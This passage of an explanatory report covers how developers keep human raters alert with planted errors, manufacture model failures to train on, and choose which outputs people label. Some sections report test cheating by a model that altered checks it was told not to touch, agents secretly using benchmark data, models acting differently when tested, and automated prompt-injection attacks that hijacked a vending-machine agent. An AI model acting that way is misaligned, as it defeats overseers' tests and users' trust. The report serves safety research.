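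The company can make such counting useless by showing each planted error to no more raters than an ordinary output. It then needs a steady supply of new planted errors, which are easiest to make by adding errors to that week's correct outputs. The company should keep the unaltered versions out of the queue, because a rater who sees both may notice the difference.

Altered outputs can also be easy to spot for the wrong reason, like the badly placed bombs. If someone changes the total on an invoice but leaves the working for the old total, a rater can spot the contradiction without checking the discount. A person should therefore read each planted error before it goes into the queue. Checco and colleagues add that gold items need clear, objective answers. Otherwise the company will penalise raters for reasonable disagreements.

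Raters can know that some errors are planted, as long as they don't know which ones. Chen and Howe's participants knew, and the planted errors still changed how they searched.

### Protecting the training labels

The company should record which outputs it planted and remove the raters' verdicts on them before training. Otherwise, any planted errors that raters approved would count as good work. The errors they caught can also mislead the reward model, because with 2,375 planted errors, most rejections would be of altered outputs, and the model might learn to recognise the alterations. Developers sometimes train on manufactured errors deliberately, but they then use the known answers as labels instead of the raters' verdicts.

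Removing the planted outputs doesn't undo their effect on the other labels. The rater described earlier tries to make as few mistakes as possible. If planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs to 20% and this rater adjusts fully, they catch 62 real errors in a late week instead of 10, but also reject about 450 correct outputs instead of five. An expert could reread these rejections in about 26 hours, compared with more than 600 hours for the whole queue. Without this second reading, the mistaken rejections would go into the training data.

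When raters give probabilities, the company can correct them directly. The odds that an output is wrong are 1 to 4 in a queue with 20% errors but 1 to 99 among the policy's own outputs, so the company should multiply a rater's odds by 4/99. A stated probability of 50% becomes about 4%, and 90% becomes about 27%. This is Epping and colleagues' formula with α = 1 and β = −3.2.

The calculation assumes that raters know how common errors are in the queue and fully account for it. Real raters may do so only partly, so it would be safer to estimate the correction from gold items, weighting the correct and wrong ones by how often each occurs in real work.

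### Making it worthwhile to read

Planted errors can also restore the reward for careful reading, which shrinks as the policy improves. A similar problem arises in some designs for blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many computers. These designs pay people for each error they find in other people's calculations. If nobody cheats, there are no errors to find, so people stop checking and cheating becomes safe. Truebit, a system proposed in 2017, deals with this by occasionally making someone submit a wrong answer, called a *forced error*, and paying a jackpot to those who catch it.

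The company could do the same. Suppose careful reading costs a rater 60 cents' worth of time per output and reveals every error. The company adds 200 planted errors and 200 outputs known to be correct, for a total of 10,400 outputs. It pays $32 for each planted error that a rater rejects and deducts $32 for each known-correct output that a rater rejects. Reading everything costs the raters $6,240 and earns them $6,400. Raters who approve everything or reject everything earn nothing.

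Paying raters a bonus for each planted error they catch lets the bonus stay the same as the policy improves. Without planted errors, a catch would have to be worth $60 at an error rate of 1% and $600 at 0.1%. The company also doesn't need an expert to settle each claim, since it already knows the answers. But the scheme isn't cheaper than paying for real errors, because the bonuses still have to cover the cost of reading every output. It also only pays raters to find the kinds of error that the company thinks to plant, and it fails if raters can tell which outputs are gold.

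### Comparisons and live work

There is little published evidence on planted errors in preference labelling, where raters choose between two outputs. The company could take a correct output, add an error to a copy and ask which version is better. Raters who notice nothing will still pick the right one half the time, so

share of errors noticed = 2 × share of correct choices − 1

If raters choose the correct version 80% of the time, they noticed about 60% of the errors. A harder and more useful test would put the error in the better-written of two outputs, because raters who judge mainly by style would then choose the wrong one.

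Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts also planted errors, but only to measure how many testers would refuse a dangerous command. Planting errors regularly in real work would need a safeguard that raters' queues don't, because a reviewer's approval can trigger a real action. If a pharmacist approves a planted overdose, the software has to block the order before it reaches a patient. It also has to tell the pharmacist immediately that the order was planted, as airport systems do, so that nobody wastes time following it up.

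## Producing failures to train on

Planted errors can keep raters alert, but the policy still has only 100 real failures a week to learn from. A developer can produce more failures by prompting the policy to write wrong answers, restarting it from a point where it once made a mistake, or searching for inputs that make it fail. With each method, the hypothetical company needs to know whether these failures resemble the ones its customers receive, and who decides that they are failures.

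### Asking for a wrong answer

The most direct method is to have the model write wrong answers on purpose. Yang and colleagues tried this on maths problems that their models had solved eight times out of eight. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, because all eight answers earn the same reward. They therefore kept six correct answers and had the model write two wrong ones. They told it to solve the problem like a student with one subtle, plausible misconception, to follow the misconception consistently without mentioning it, and to finish with an incorrect answer.

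The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with two written failures per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| GRPO at a higher temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| GRPO with a reward model's score added | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| GRPO with three imaginary failures per group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with correct working but a wrong final answer | 27.7 | 33.4 |
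| Imitating a stronger model's solutions | 27.5 | 35.6 |

Training on written failures beat GRPO by about 2.5 points on both models, a relative gain of 9.0% for the smaller and 6.4% for the larger. Three repeated runs on the smaller model gave similar gains, with averages varying by about half a point between runs. On a third model, from another family, the gain was 0.7 points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, changed the averages by less than a point in either direction, so it may have had no real effect.

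The imaginary failures help to show why the written ones worked. Zero-padding adds zeros to the list of rewards before the algorithm calculates the mean and standard deviation, so correct answers score above average even when the group contains no wrong ones. With three zeros, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.61, slightly more than the +0.58 in a group with two written failures. Yet the larger model ended up more than five points lower with zero-padding than with written failures, so the content of the wrong answers evidently mattered, at least for that model.

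Swapping only the final answer led to worse results than ordinary GRPO. The larger model scored 4.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 27.4% after ordinary GRPO. GRPO gives every word in an output the same advantage, so it penalised the sound working along with the wrong answer. The company could do similar damage by changing $204 to $225 on correct invoices and training its policy on the results, though these invoices might work well as tests for raters.

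Written failures also raised the average by 1.8 points when only 40% of the problems were saturated. In another run, Yang and colleagues looked for newly saturated problems every ten training steps and found 443 by step 80. A developer can therefore keep training on problems after they become saturated.

A policy can deliberately make only the mistakes it can identify as mistakes, which limits the method. If it wrongly classes a contract clause as unimportant, it won't leave the clause out when someone asks for a bad summary. It may make a more obvious error instead, and training on that error would do little to stop it omitting the clause from ordinary summaries. Yang and colleagues warn that badly made wrong answers could teach a superficial difference between good answers and bad ones, and they tested the method mainly on problems with checkable answers.

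### Restarting from a wrong turn

A policy that solves a problem 127 times out of 128 has made one genuine mistake, and a developer can reuse it. Kim and colleagues call their way of doing this *failure-prefix conditioning*. It works as follows:

1. The model attempts each of 7,500 problems 128 times. The researchers keep the 2,147 problems with between one and seven wrong answers.
2. They take one wrong attempt at each of these problems.
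3. They cut it off after 10% of its length, after 20%, and so on up to 90%.
4. The model continues 32 times from each of the nine openings, and a program records how often it reaches the right answer.
5. The researchers keep the opening with a success rate closest to 50%.
6. They train the model to continue from that opening, with a reward only for a correct final answer.

The target is 50% because GRPO learns most from a prompt when the policy fails half the time.

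Ordinary training on these problems had barely helped. Restarting from wrong openings raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 44.5.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Openings with about 50% success | 44.5 |
| Openings with about 25% success | 44.2 |
| Openings with about 75% success | 43.9 |
| Every wrong attempt cut halfway | 44.3 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 44.0 |
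| Openings with about 50% success, plus the unsaturated problems | 42.3 |

The new problems did slightly better, at 44.4, when the model could write longer answers, so the two approaches are about equally good. The openings are more practical because nobody has to find harder problems. It is less clear why adding the unsaturated problems reduced the gain, but Kim and colleagues suggest that many of them soon became saturated too.

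Training on the same openings also stopped bringing improvement after 600 steps. The researchers then had the improved model attempt all the problems again, cut new openings from its mistakes, and trained it for another 600 steps. This raised the score to 45.0.

Training on wrong openings had a cost, which shows up on 131 test questions that all the compared models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong:

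| Where the model starts | Original model | After training on wrong openings |
|---|---|---|
| From the question | 50.3% correct | 53.4% correct |
| After the first 30% of a wrong attempt | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| After the first 30% of a correct attempt | 70.3% | 65.5% |

The trained model recovers better from a bad start but makes less use of a good one. It seems to have learned to rely less on earlier text, whether or not that text is sound. Overall accuracy still rose, but the company might not want a model that makes less use of a lawyer's sound, half-finished draft.

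These failures resemble natural ones more closely than written failures do, because they begin with the policy's own mistakes. But the mistake is part of the prompt, so training teaches the policy to recover from it without directly making it less likely. That suits long mathematical reasoning, where the model can correct a mistake in a later step, but not a policy that answers "$225" in a single line. The method also can't use problems that the model solved in all 128 attempts.

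### Forcing less likely choices

Liang and colleagues make failures more common by changing how the policy picks each token. They take the five most likely next tokens, drop any with a probability below 3%, and choose among the rest with equal probability. Suppose the company's policy is applying a discount and gives a 90% probability to "15%" and 6% to "$15", with everything else below 3%. Ordinary sampling would choose "$15", the wrong discount, 6% of the time, while their method would choose it half the time.

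In each group of 16 outputs, eight come from ordinary sampling and eight from the constrained method. The reward variance of the whole group is

½ (variance of ordinary half + variance of constrained half) + ¼ (difference between their average rewards)²

If all eight ordinary outputs and six of the eight constrained ones are correct, the variance in correctness across all sixteen is ½ × 0.1875 + ¼ × 0.25², or about 0.11. If all sixteen were correct, it would be zero.

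After training on MATH with the new method, a four-billion-parameter model scored 41.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 26.6% after ordinary GRPO. When Liang and colleagues trained on a harder collection of problems, the advantage almost disappeared, with the new method reaching 56.0% and ordinary GRPO 54.1%. This makes sense if the method mainly supplies failures that harder problems would produce anyway.

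The method worked less well when Yang and colleagues tried it on fully saturated problems. It raised the smaller model's average from 28.9 to 30.9 but lowered the larger one's from 38.7 to 36.8. On the model from another family, it lowered the average from 25.0 to 17.4. One possible reason is that they limited answers to 4,096 tokens during training, while the original experiment allowed the larger model 12,000. Constrained sampling made that model's answers longer, so the tighter limit may have cut some off. The smaller groups and the choice of problems could also have mattered.

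A deeper problem is that many individually plausible choices can add up to an implausible output. If the method picks an option with a 5% probability at ten points, ordinary sampling would make the same ten choices about once in 10 trillion attempts. Training may then penalise failures that no customer would have received. The 3% cut-off limits this problem. When Liang and colleagues lowered it to 1%, the larger model's score on the 2025 AIME fell to 35.0%.

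### Learning where to look from weaker models

All these methods start from prompts that the company already has, but its policy may fail on prompts that nobody has tried. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied how to find such failures when they are extremely rare. One AI agent in the study controlled a simulated human body and had to keep it standing. After 300,000 training attempts, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts, which is too rarely to learn what causes the falls.

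Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. The researchers used those falls to train a *failure predictor*, which estimates how likely a fall is, given the body's starting position and the agent's stage of training. They then drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The search typically needed 33 attempts instead of 110,000. For a simulated car, it needed five instead of 1,000.

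Failures found this way are much more common than they would be in ordinary use, but a developer can correct for that:

natural failure rate = average of (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) × (natural probability of the start / its probability in the search)

If the search tries a certain kind of start ten times as often as it would naturally occur, each failure from such a start counts as a tenth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 attempts with this method, and 510,000 with random sampling, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

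The predictor works only if weaker agents fail in related ways. The researchers also tried simply replaying the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This found no failures for one agent, although that agent could still fall. It had apparently learned to handle those positions but not others like them. A company that retests its policy only on old failures could likewise wrongly conclude that the policy no longer fails.

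The company's early errors might help predict some late ones, such as mistakes in long invoices. They are less useful for predicting errors that raters overlook. If raters approved most of the incomplete contract summaries early in training, the predictor would learn to classify the prompts that produced them as safe.

### People who search for failures

People can search for failures that no program can recognise. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, using a system that was supposed to continue short stories without injuring anyone in them. A *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, played a role similar to a reward model's by screening the continuations and rejecting those with injuries.

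Contractors tried to write passages that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, and other people checked whether each passage really described one. The researchers added these passages to the training data and had GPT-3 reword some of them to get more. Later, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Developers call this repeated cycle of attack and retraining *adversarial training*.

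Afterwards, the contractors needed an average of 26 minutes with the tool to fool the classifier, up from 13 for the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also seemed less serious. One passage that fooled the original classifier described a character who had lost his only hand, while a later one implied that somebody's father was dead.

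The researchers found no improvement on ordinary passages. With a very strict cut-off that rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, the original classifier missed only two of 2,447 injurious ones. The later versions missed two or three. The original missed so few that the test could hardly have detected any benefit, even though people had labeled about 100,000 passages at least twice each.

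The time needed to find a failure also depends on who is looking. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, but when the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures. So a company should be wary of concluding that its reward model is safe just because its usual testers have run out of ideas.

### Models that search for failures

Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to do the attacking. Four years later, this approach works very well for some kinds of failure. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in other models, partly because OpenAI's latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual robustness tests. GPT‑Red looks for *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in emails, websites or other material an AI agent reads.

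GPT-Red and the models defending against it trained at the same time, so each had to adapt as the other improved. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In one test, it took control of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changed prices and cancelled other customers' orders.

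The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained using GPT-Red, failed one-sixth as often on a benchmark of direct prompt injections as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. Some of the improvement may have come from other differences between the two models. Prompt injections also suit automatic search particularly well, because a program can often check whether an agent has made a fraudulent payment or uploaded a password file. It is harder for a program to check whether a contract summary leaves out something important.

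Finding more failures doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. If 950 of the company's 1,000 manufactured failures used the same trick, the policy could learn to avoid that trick and little else. The company should therefore count the kinds of failure as well as the total.

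### Tests that look like tests

Other tools search for failures of character as well as security. Anthropic released one, Petri, in October 2025. According to Anthropic, Petri has an AI agent hold long conversations with the model under test, using simulated users and tools, and then scores the model's behaviour. Its first tests covered 14 leading models and found problems such as deception, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version that added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder for models to recognise.

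A model may behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it, so it matters whether it can recognize a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, checked how realistic Petri's conversations were. They showed an AI judge one test conversation and one real one, and asked which was the test. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would choose wrongly half the time. In 50 programming tests, it chose wrongly only 4.6% of the time. When the researchers gave Petri real system instructions, tools and program code, this rose to 32.8%.

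In these tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a program that could not pass one of its checks, and the user had told it not to alter the checks. Making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often it cheated. That is mildly reassuring, but the judge could still usually tell the tests from real use, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost sure that a situation is real.

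Some situations look like tests no matter how carefully they are built. When the model under test learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, real materials alone almost never fooled the judge. With both real materials and a rewritten scenario, the judge was fooled 19.3% of the time. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations that involved harmful requests. The rare, serious failures that developers most want to reproduce may be the hardest to make realistic. Training on unrealistic versions might teach a model to behave well in tests without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

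Training against known failures can still carry over to somewhat different situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in Petri conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could improve their methods only because benchmarks already measured these failures. Some agents also tried to cheat, for example by secretly using benchmark data, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded the 2.4% of cases in which they detected this.

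### When only people can judge

Several of these methods become very expensive without an automatic checker. Choosing the openings for the full version of failure-prefix conditioning took 960,000 verdicts on complete attempts and about 618,000 on continuations. At $1 per human label, those verdicts would cost nearly $1.6 million before training began. Kim and colleagues suggest sampling 16 attempts per problem first and continuing only with problems that the model always solves, but those first attempts would still need 120,000 labels. Constrained sampling also needs a verdict on every output, because nobody knows in advance which less likely choices lead to errors.

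A reward model could judge the outputs with little human effort, but the search would then miss any error that the reward model scores as highly as correct work.

Written failures are easier to use when people judge the outputs. The company can have its policy add a mistake to an output and record separately what the mistake is. A person then only has to confirm it. If this takes 30 seconds instead of three minutes, checking 2,000 written failures takes 17 hours instead of 100. Developers similarly insert bugs into programs to train AI reviewers.

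Ziegler and colleagues' method already relies on human judgement. If the company's staff could also find a failure every 26 minutes, they would need about 87 hours to find 200, compared with 1,000 hours of reading random outputs at a 1% error rate. But some of these failures might be outputs that a person can write but the policy never would. Training on those would correct the reward model's scores with little effect on the policy.

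The company can test whether its manufactured failures are useful by setting aside real ones, such as errors from customer complaints and expert audits. It would train one reward model with the manufactured failures and another without them, then compare how often each scores the real errors below correct answers to the same prompts. With only 50 real errors, a rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a modest improvement could be too small to detect.

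## Choosing which outputs people read

Real errors are the best test of manufactured ones, and a company can collect more real errors by choosing which outputs its raters read. In a late week, a rater who reads the outputs in order sees 99 correct ones for every error. *Active learning* means having people label the outputs whose labels are likely to change the model most.

### Reading suspicious outputs first

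A *screener* is an automatic check that decides which outputs people read. It could be the reward model, another AI model or a simple program that recalculates invoices. Suppose the company's screener flags 500 of the 10,000 outputs in a late week, and those 500 contain 80 of the week's 100 errors. Raters who read only the flagged outputs see an error rate of 16% instead of 1%.

| | Read everything | Read only flagged outputs |
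|---|---|---|
| Reading time, at 3 minutes each | 500 hours | 25 hours |
| Errors in the queue | 100 | 80 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 64 |
| Correct outputs rejected | about 130 | 21 |
| Rejections that are right | 32% | 75% |

The table assumes that when errors become more frequent, the raters' hit rate rises from 60% back to its early level of 80%, and their false-alarm rate from 1.3% back to 5%. If so, they catch slightly more errors in a twentieth of the time. The last two rows are probably too optimistic, because the correct outputs that a screener flags tend to look more suspicious than most correct outputs.

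### Rules for choosing comparisons

Choosing pairs is harder, because a rater's choice can be informative even when neither output contains an error. Suppose the company trains three reward models on the same labels, each from a different random start. Each predicts the probability that a rater will prefer the first output in a pair.

| Pair | Three predictions | Uncertainty | Disagreement | Expected information |
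|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two correct invoices with different layouts | 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| B: two contract summaries, one with a clause missing | 10%, 50%, 90% | 1.00 bits | 0.11 | 0.35 bits |
| C: a confident misquotation and a correct answer | 99%, 99%, 99% | 0.08 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

The simplest rule selects the pairs with the greatest uncertainty about the rater's choice. It uses the earlier formula for the average information in a verdict, H(p), where p is now the average prediction:

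uncertainty = H(p)

This peaks at p = 50%, so the rule treats pairs A and B alike. But the models all predict that raters are evenly split on A, so one more label would add little information. Their predictions for B differ, so a label there would help show which model is right.

A second rule therefore measures disagreement within the group of models, called an *ensemble*:

disagreement = average of (each model's prediction − average prediction)²

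The third rule calculates how much information a label should provide about the reward model itself:

expected information = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of the separate predictions

The second term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the company knew which model was right. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this rule to a robot that shows a person two movements and asks which is better.

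These rules score pairs one at a time, so they may select fifty pairs that all settle the same question. *D-optimal design*, a method from classical statistics, scores a whole batch. The last layer of a reward model typically describes each output by a list of numbers, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight. If x is the difference between the two lists in a pair, and p is the predicted preference, the batch provides the information matrix

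M = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The rule selects the batch for which M has the largest determinant, a number that measures how precisely the labels determine all the weights together. Suppose there are only two features, length and accuracy, and every p is 50%. If a batch has two pairs, and the outputs in each pair differ by one unit of length but not in accuracy, the determinant is 0 because the labels provide no information about the accuracy weight. If the outputs in one pair differ by one unit of length only, and those in the other differ by one unit of accuracy only, the determinant is 0.0625.

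The formula favours pairs whose outputs differ a lot but whose winner is hard to predict. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair with an easily predicted winner to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

In a late week, 98% of random pairs contain two correct outputs, and many of these will have predictions near 50%. The uncertainty rule could easily use the whole labelling budget on questions of layout. The other rules reduce this risk but don't remove it, since reward models can also disagree about layout.

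### How many labels the rules save

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on two Anthropic data sets about helpful and harmless answers, using outputs from three small language models. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of people. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier labels did best and gave the most stable results. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped.

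*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a less consistent advantage on Anthropic data. D-optimal design did well early but improved little after that, while the uncertainty rule started slowly and eventually almost caught up with the best method.

The largest reported reduction in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a nine-billion-parameter model with fewer than 20,000 labels and matched the performance of ordinary RLHF with 200,000. For each prompt, the model generated 16 outputs. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one shared reward model, predicted the preference for every possible pair, and the system requested a label for the pair on which the networks disagreed most.

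One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of outputs was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The ordinary method collected all its labels on the starting model's outputs, while the new one updated the policy and reward model after every 64 labels. Even when the system picked pairs at random, these frequent updates gave much better results than the ordinary method, though not as good as with selection. A larger reward model simulated the human choices. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels could achieve what would otherwise take a billion, but this projection extends a fitted curve far beyond their data.

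Choosing from 16 outputs could also help the hypothetical company. If every output has a 1% chance of being wrong, 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one error, whereas only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one. With a perfect selection rule, raters could see about seven times as many pairs with one right and one wrong output. This would require a way to identify which output was likely to be wrong, and the benefit would be smaller if the errors were concentrated in a few prompts.

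### When random selection does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to seven billion parameters and found no consistent advantage for active selection over random selection. Their rule first chose the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs of outputs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

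This test covered only one rule, which was unpromising by the D-optimal formula because a large predicted difference makes p(1 − p) small. AI judges also supplied the labels almost instantly, so the extra computing time mattered more than it would to a company whose raters spend three minutes on each output. Active selection did help with one of the four models, Gemma-2B, by mostly preventing the severe damage to general abilities that random selection sometimes caused during training for harmlessness.

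Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from a modern policy are already informative enough. That may be true for tone and helpfulness, but probably not for errors that occur in 1% of outputs.

Results also vary between tasks. In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) trained two models for four rounds, with 300 new labels per round. The table compares random selection with whichever of three standard rules did best. All three rules are based on uncertainty or predicted preference.

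| Model and task | Before training | Random selection | Best standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, school mathematics | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3, competition mathematics | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3, physics | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3, school mathematics | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3, competition mathematics | 69.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3, physics | 35.9% | 44.1% | 52.5% |

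Choosing the best of three rules after seeing the results makes active selection look better than it is. Even so, active selection gained at most one percentage point in the two cases where the model was already right most of the time. The company's late policy is also right most of the time, so active selection may help it little too. But these scores measure average accuracy and could hide a gain on a rare kind of error.

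A poor rule can also do worse than random selection. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, combined a few human labels with many from AI judges. They measured how far the resulting policy fell short of one based on a large set of human preferences. The average shortfall was 8.9 before the new labels. It fell to 4.9 with random selection and 2.5 with D-optimal design, but rose to 13.4 with the uncertainty rule. However, predictions of people's choices were equally accurate after random selection and D-optimal design, at 58.2%, so the benefit of D-optimal design may be small in practice.

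Real people are also less predictable than simulated raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used simulated labels in its main experiments on control tasks. When the researchers switched to crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

An AI judge can label the easy outputs and leave the doubtful ones to people. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find the labels that an AI judge probably got wrong:

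1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and rank the pairs by how strongly its scores support GPT-4o's choice.
3. Where the scores contradict the choice most strongly, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
4. People label the next most doubtful pairs.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable, then repeat the process.

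The method works because a reward model learns the patterns in most of the labels, so an isolated mistake tends to stand out. On a data set of chatbot conversations, agreement with human preferences rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o alone to 89.6%, with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On a set of text summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%, with human labels on 7%.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies on the full data sets and compared their outputs with those of the starting model.

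| Labels used | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting was only part of the reason for the improvement. The researchers also counted each human label several times in training and left out many doubtful AI labels. Without those steps, five rounds of targeted labelling raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random human labels apparently didn't get the same treatment, so the table probably overstates the benefit of choosing the right pairs. The results suggest that a company with a few good labels should count them more heavily in training, or the many AI labels will outweigh them.

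In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI fact-checker's confidence to decide when to rely on human verdicts. The AI checked 1,918 sentences 50 times each, all written by Gemini, and its confidence in a verdict was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common one. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the majority verdict of several people.

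| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People | 80.6% correct | 71.3% correct |
| Combination | 89.3% correct | 71.3% correct |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but better on the sentences where it was unsure, so combining the two was more accurate than using either alone. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new ones. Accuracy reached 91.3% in a later experiment that gave people the search results and quotations the AI had found.

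The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences. So this real screener flagged 15% of the items and captured 47% of the mistakes, much worse than the invented company's 5% and 80%. The AI made the other 125 or so mistakes with higher confidence. The combined system accepted them all, and they made up about three-fifths of its remaining mistakes.

### Errors that nobody thinks to check

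Researchers call such confident mistakes *unknown unknowns*. Pair C in the earlier table is an example. All three reward models assign a 99% probability to raters preferring the misquotation, so the pair scores close to zero on every rule, and a rater may never see it.

An ensemble offers little protection against this because its members learn from the same labels. If raters have regularly approved confident misquotations, all the members will learn to approve them. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues' method has a similar gap, because the reward model can learn a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently and rank the bad labels among the most reliable. They do have people check some pairs from the top of the ranking, but these are less than 0.1% of the data, which is enough to reveal a general misunderstanding but not a rare error.

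The gap can widen over repeated rounds of training, as it does with errors that raters miss. If each round halves the number of errors that the company's screener captures, starting from 80, and leaves the other 20 unchanged, the screener captures only 10 of the 30 errors that remain after three rounds. The share it captures falls from 80% to 33%.

The company could pay people to find errors that the screener confidently passed, an approach known as "Beat the Machine". It could offer a reward for each passed output that an expert confirms is wrong, and pay more when the screener was more confident. The 9,500 unflagged outputs contain 20 errors, so someone reading them in random order would need about 24 hours to find each one. The contractors who attacked Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier needed only 26 minutes per failure with a highlighting tool, though they could write their own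 passages. People paid this way will mostly find the kinds of errors they think to look for.

A second approach is to look for outputs unlike those that people have already checked. Xu, Parmar and colleagues had a model answer each question eight times. They would normally have trusted the most common answer if enough of the eight agreed. Among the questions that met this threshold, they selected those whose internal representations were least similar to those of questions the model had answered correctly before. Between 83% and 87% of the selected answers were wrong, compared with 70–74% when they selected the cases with the least agreement.

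Errors were fairly easy to find in that experiment because the model was weak. Even after training, it solved only 44% of the school mathematics problems and 14% of the competition ones. The result doesn't show that the method can find 20 errors among 9,500 outputs. The method also depends on unusual questions causing the errors, but a policy could easily misquote the most ordinary contract.

*Diversity sampling* makes sure people read some outputs of every kind. Suppose the unflagged outputs fall into 20 kinds, and one kind, consisting of 200 leases, contains 10 of the 20 remaining errors. A random sample of 500 outputs would include about 11 leases, with a 42% chance that at least one of them contains an error. If raters instead read 25 outputs of each kind, the chance is about 75%. But if the company groups its outputs by length or language and the errors aren't concentrated in any of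 those groups, this works no better than random sampling.

### What a clean audit proves

Random audits can reveal kinds of error that nobody anticipated, because they don't depend on anyone's idea of what looks suspicious. Suppose the company's raters read a random 500 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, which takes another 25 hours, and find no errors. If a share e of the unflagged outputs were wrong, the chance of this result would be about

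(1 − e)^500

This is 5% when e is 0.6%, so the audit can't rule out an error rate of 0.6%, or 57 errors. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs read. In this example there are actually 20 errors, and about a third of such audits would miss them all.

The company can combine audits from several weeks if neither the policy nor the screener has changed much. Three clean audits of 500 would lower the upper limit to 0.2%, or 19 errors a week.

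These limits assume that raters notice every error they read. If they catch only half, an audit of 500 outputs that finds no errors is consistent with an error rate as high as 1.2%, or 114 errors. Missed errors are a serious concern here because only 0.2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong, so raters who knew they were reading the audited outputs would have even less reason to expect an error than before. The company should therefore mix the audited outputs with the flagged ones and not tell raters which are which. The combined queue of 1,000 outputs would contain about 81 errors, or 8%.

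### Correcting for the choice

The combined queue gives a misleading picture of the policy, because 8% of its outputs are wrong instead of 1%. The company can correct for this, much as Uesato and colleagues did in their search for rare falls, by giving each label a weight:

weight = 1 / probability of selecting that output

Raters read every flagged output, so those labels have a weight of 1. Each unflagged output had a 500 in 9,500 chance of selection, so an audited label has a weight of 19 and stands for 19 outputs. If the audit finds one error, then

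estimated errors = (80 × 1) + (1 × 19) = 99

If the audit finds no errors, the estimate is 80, and if it finds two, the estimate is 118. The estimates average 100, which is the true figure, with a standard deviation of about 19. If the company had instead read 1,000 outputs at random, the standard deviation would have been 30, and raters would have seen only about 10 errors.

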